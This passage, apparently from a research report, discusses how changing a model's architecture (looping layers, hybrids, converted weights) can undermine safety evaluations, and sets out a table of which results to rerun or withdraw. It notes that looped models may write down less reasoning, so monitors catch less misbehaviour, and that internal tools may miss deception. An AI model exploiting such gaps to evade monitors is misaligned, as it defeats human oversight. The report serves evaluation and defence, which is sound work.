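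Converting an existing model to a new design, as Google did with DiffusionGemma, is a further risk because it changes the weights of a model that may already have had safety training. Even benign training can weaken refusals, so a developer should not assume that the converted model will still refuse the requests the original refused.

The best test would resemble the comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid. Researchers would train two models with different architectures on nearly the same data, give both the same safety training, and compare how often the models refuse harmful requests, give in to jailbreaks or mislead users. The controlled comparisons of hybrids and looped models have mostly measured loss and general ability, so they provide little evidence about whether safety results carry over.

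There is better evidence that forecasts can fail. Tandon and colleagues trained several designs with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and measured their loss on increasingly long texts. Their test-time training model kept the same small advantage over full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind as the texts got longer. A forecast based on transformers would therefore overestimate how well those recurrent models use a long document.

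Looping could cause the opposite error. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, loops helped much more with school mathematics than with recalling facts. Suppose a developer has learned from ordinary transformers that a model with a certain score on factual questions is usually too weak at reasoning to plan a cyberattack. A looped model with the same score could reason considerably better, so the developer would underestimate the danger.

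### Rechecking a looped successor

Suppose a company has tested a transformer thoroughly and then trains a successor that loops some of its layers. The company needs to work out which of the old results still apply and which depended on the old network. If the successor behaves differently, the company can act on that change before knowing whether looping caused it.

| Existing result | What to do for the looped model | Reason |
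|---|---|---|
| Test questions, scoring rules and human scores | Keep | They don't depend on the network |
| Checks on passwords, permissions and network isolation | Keep, but repeat them if the new model is better at hacking | They concern the software around the network |
| Scores for dangerous abilities | Rerun with several loop counts and the best available harness | Extra loops may raise the scores |
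| Refusal and jailbreak results | Rerun at every loop count that users can choose | Safety training may not work equally well at each |
| Rates at which monitors catch misbehaviour | Rerun | The model may write down less of its reasoning |
| Claims that a task is impossible without written reasoning | Withdraw until new tests support them | The model can take more steps in one pass |
| Findings from lenses and other internal tools | Withdraw until someone adapts the tools and checks them on each loop | The usual fitting method can miss what a loop contains |
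| Forecasts from earlier transformers | Withdraw until smaller looped models provide a new trend | Looping may help some abilities much more than others |

The company should test for dangerous abilities first, because those scores determine how much protection the model needs during the remaining tests. It can run a small set of tasks with one, two, four and eight loops, then run the full set with the number that scores highest. If the score is still rising at eight loops, the company hasn't found the model's full ability and should try more loops.

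Before relying on a tool that reads the model's internals, the company should test it on cases where the right result is already known. It could use questions like the one about Italy, where the model must work out an unstated fact, and see whether the tool finds that fact in each loop. It should also change the corresponding vector and check that the answer changes. If the tool fails these tests, its failure to find deception is little evidence that there is none.

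This procedure adds less work than it might appear from the table, because developers already repeat many tests for each release. OpenAI, for example, checked Astra against jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds of testing. The main additions are testing at a range of loop counts, checking internal tools, and withdrawing old claims. A company under pressure to release may find withdrawing claims the hardest of the three, since it leaves a gap in the safety case until the new tests are finished.

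The results would then apply only to the settings the company had tested. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that operators define and enforce the limits within which they have validated a system. If the system outgrows its safeguards, the operator should strengthen them or restrict how people can use it. For a looped model that passed its tests with up to eight loops, the company should limit its servers to eight. If the company publishes the weights, it can't enforce that limit, so it should test with as many loops as an outsider could plausibly use.
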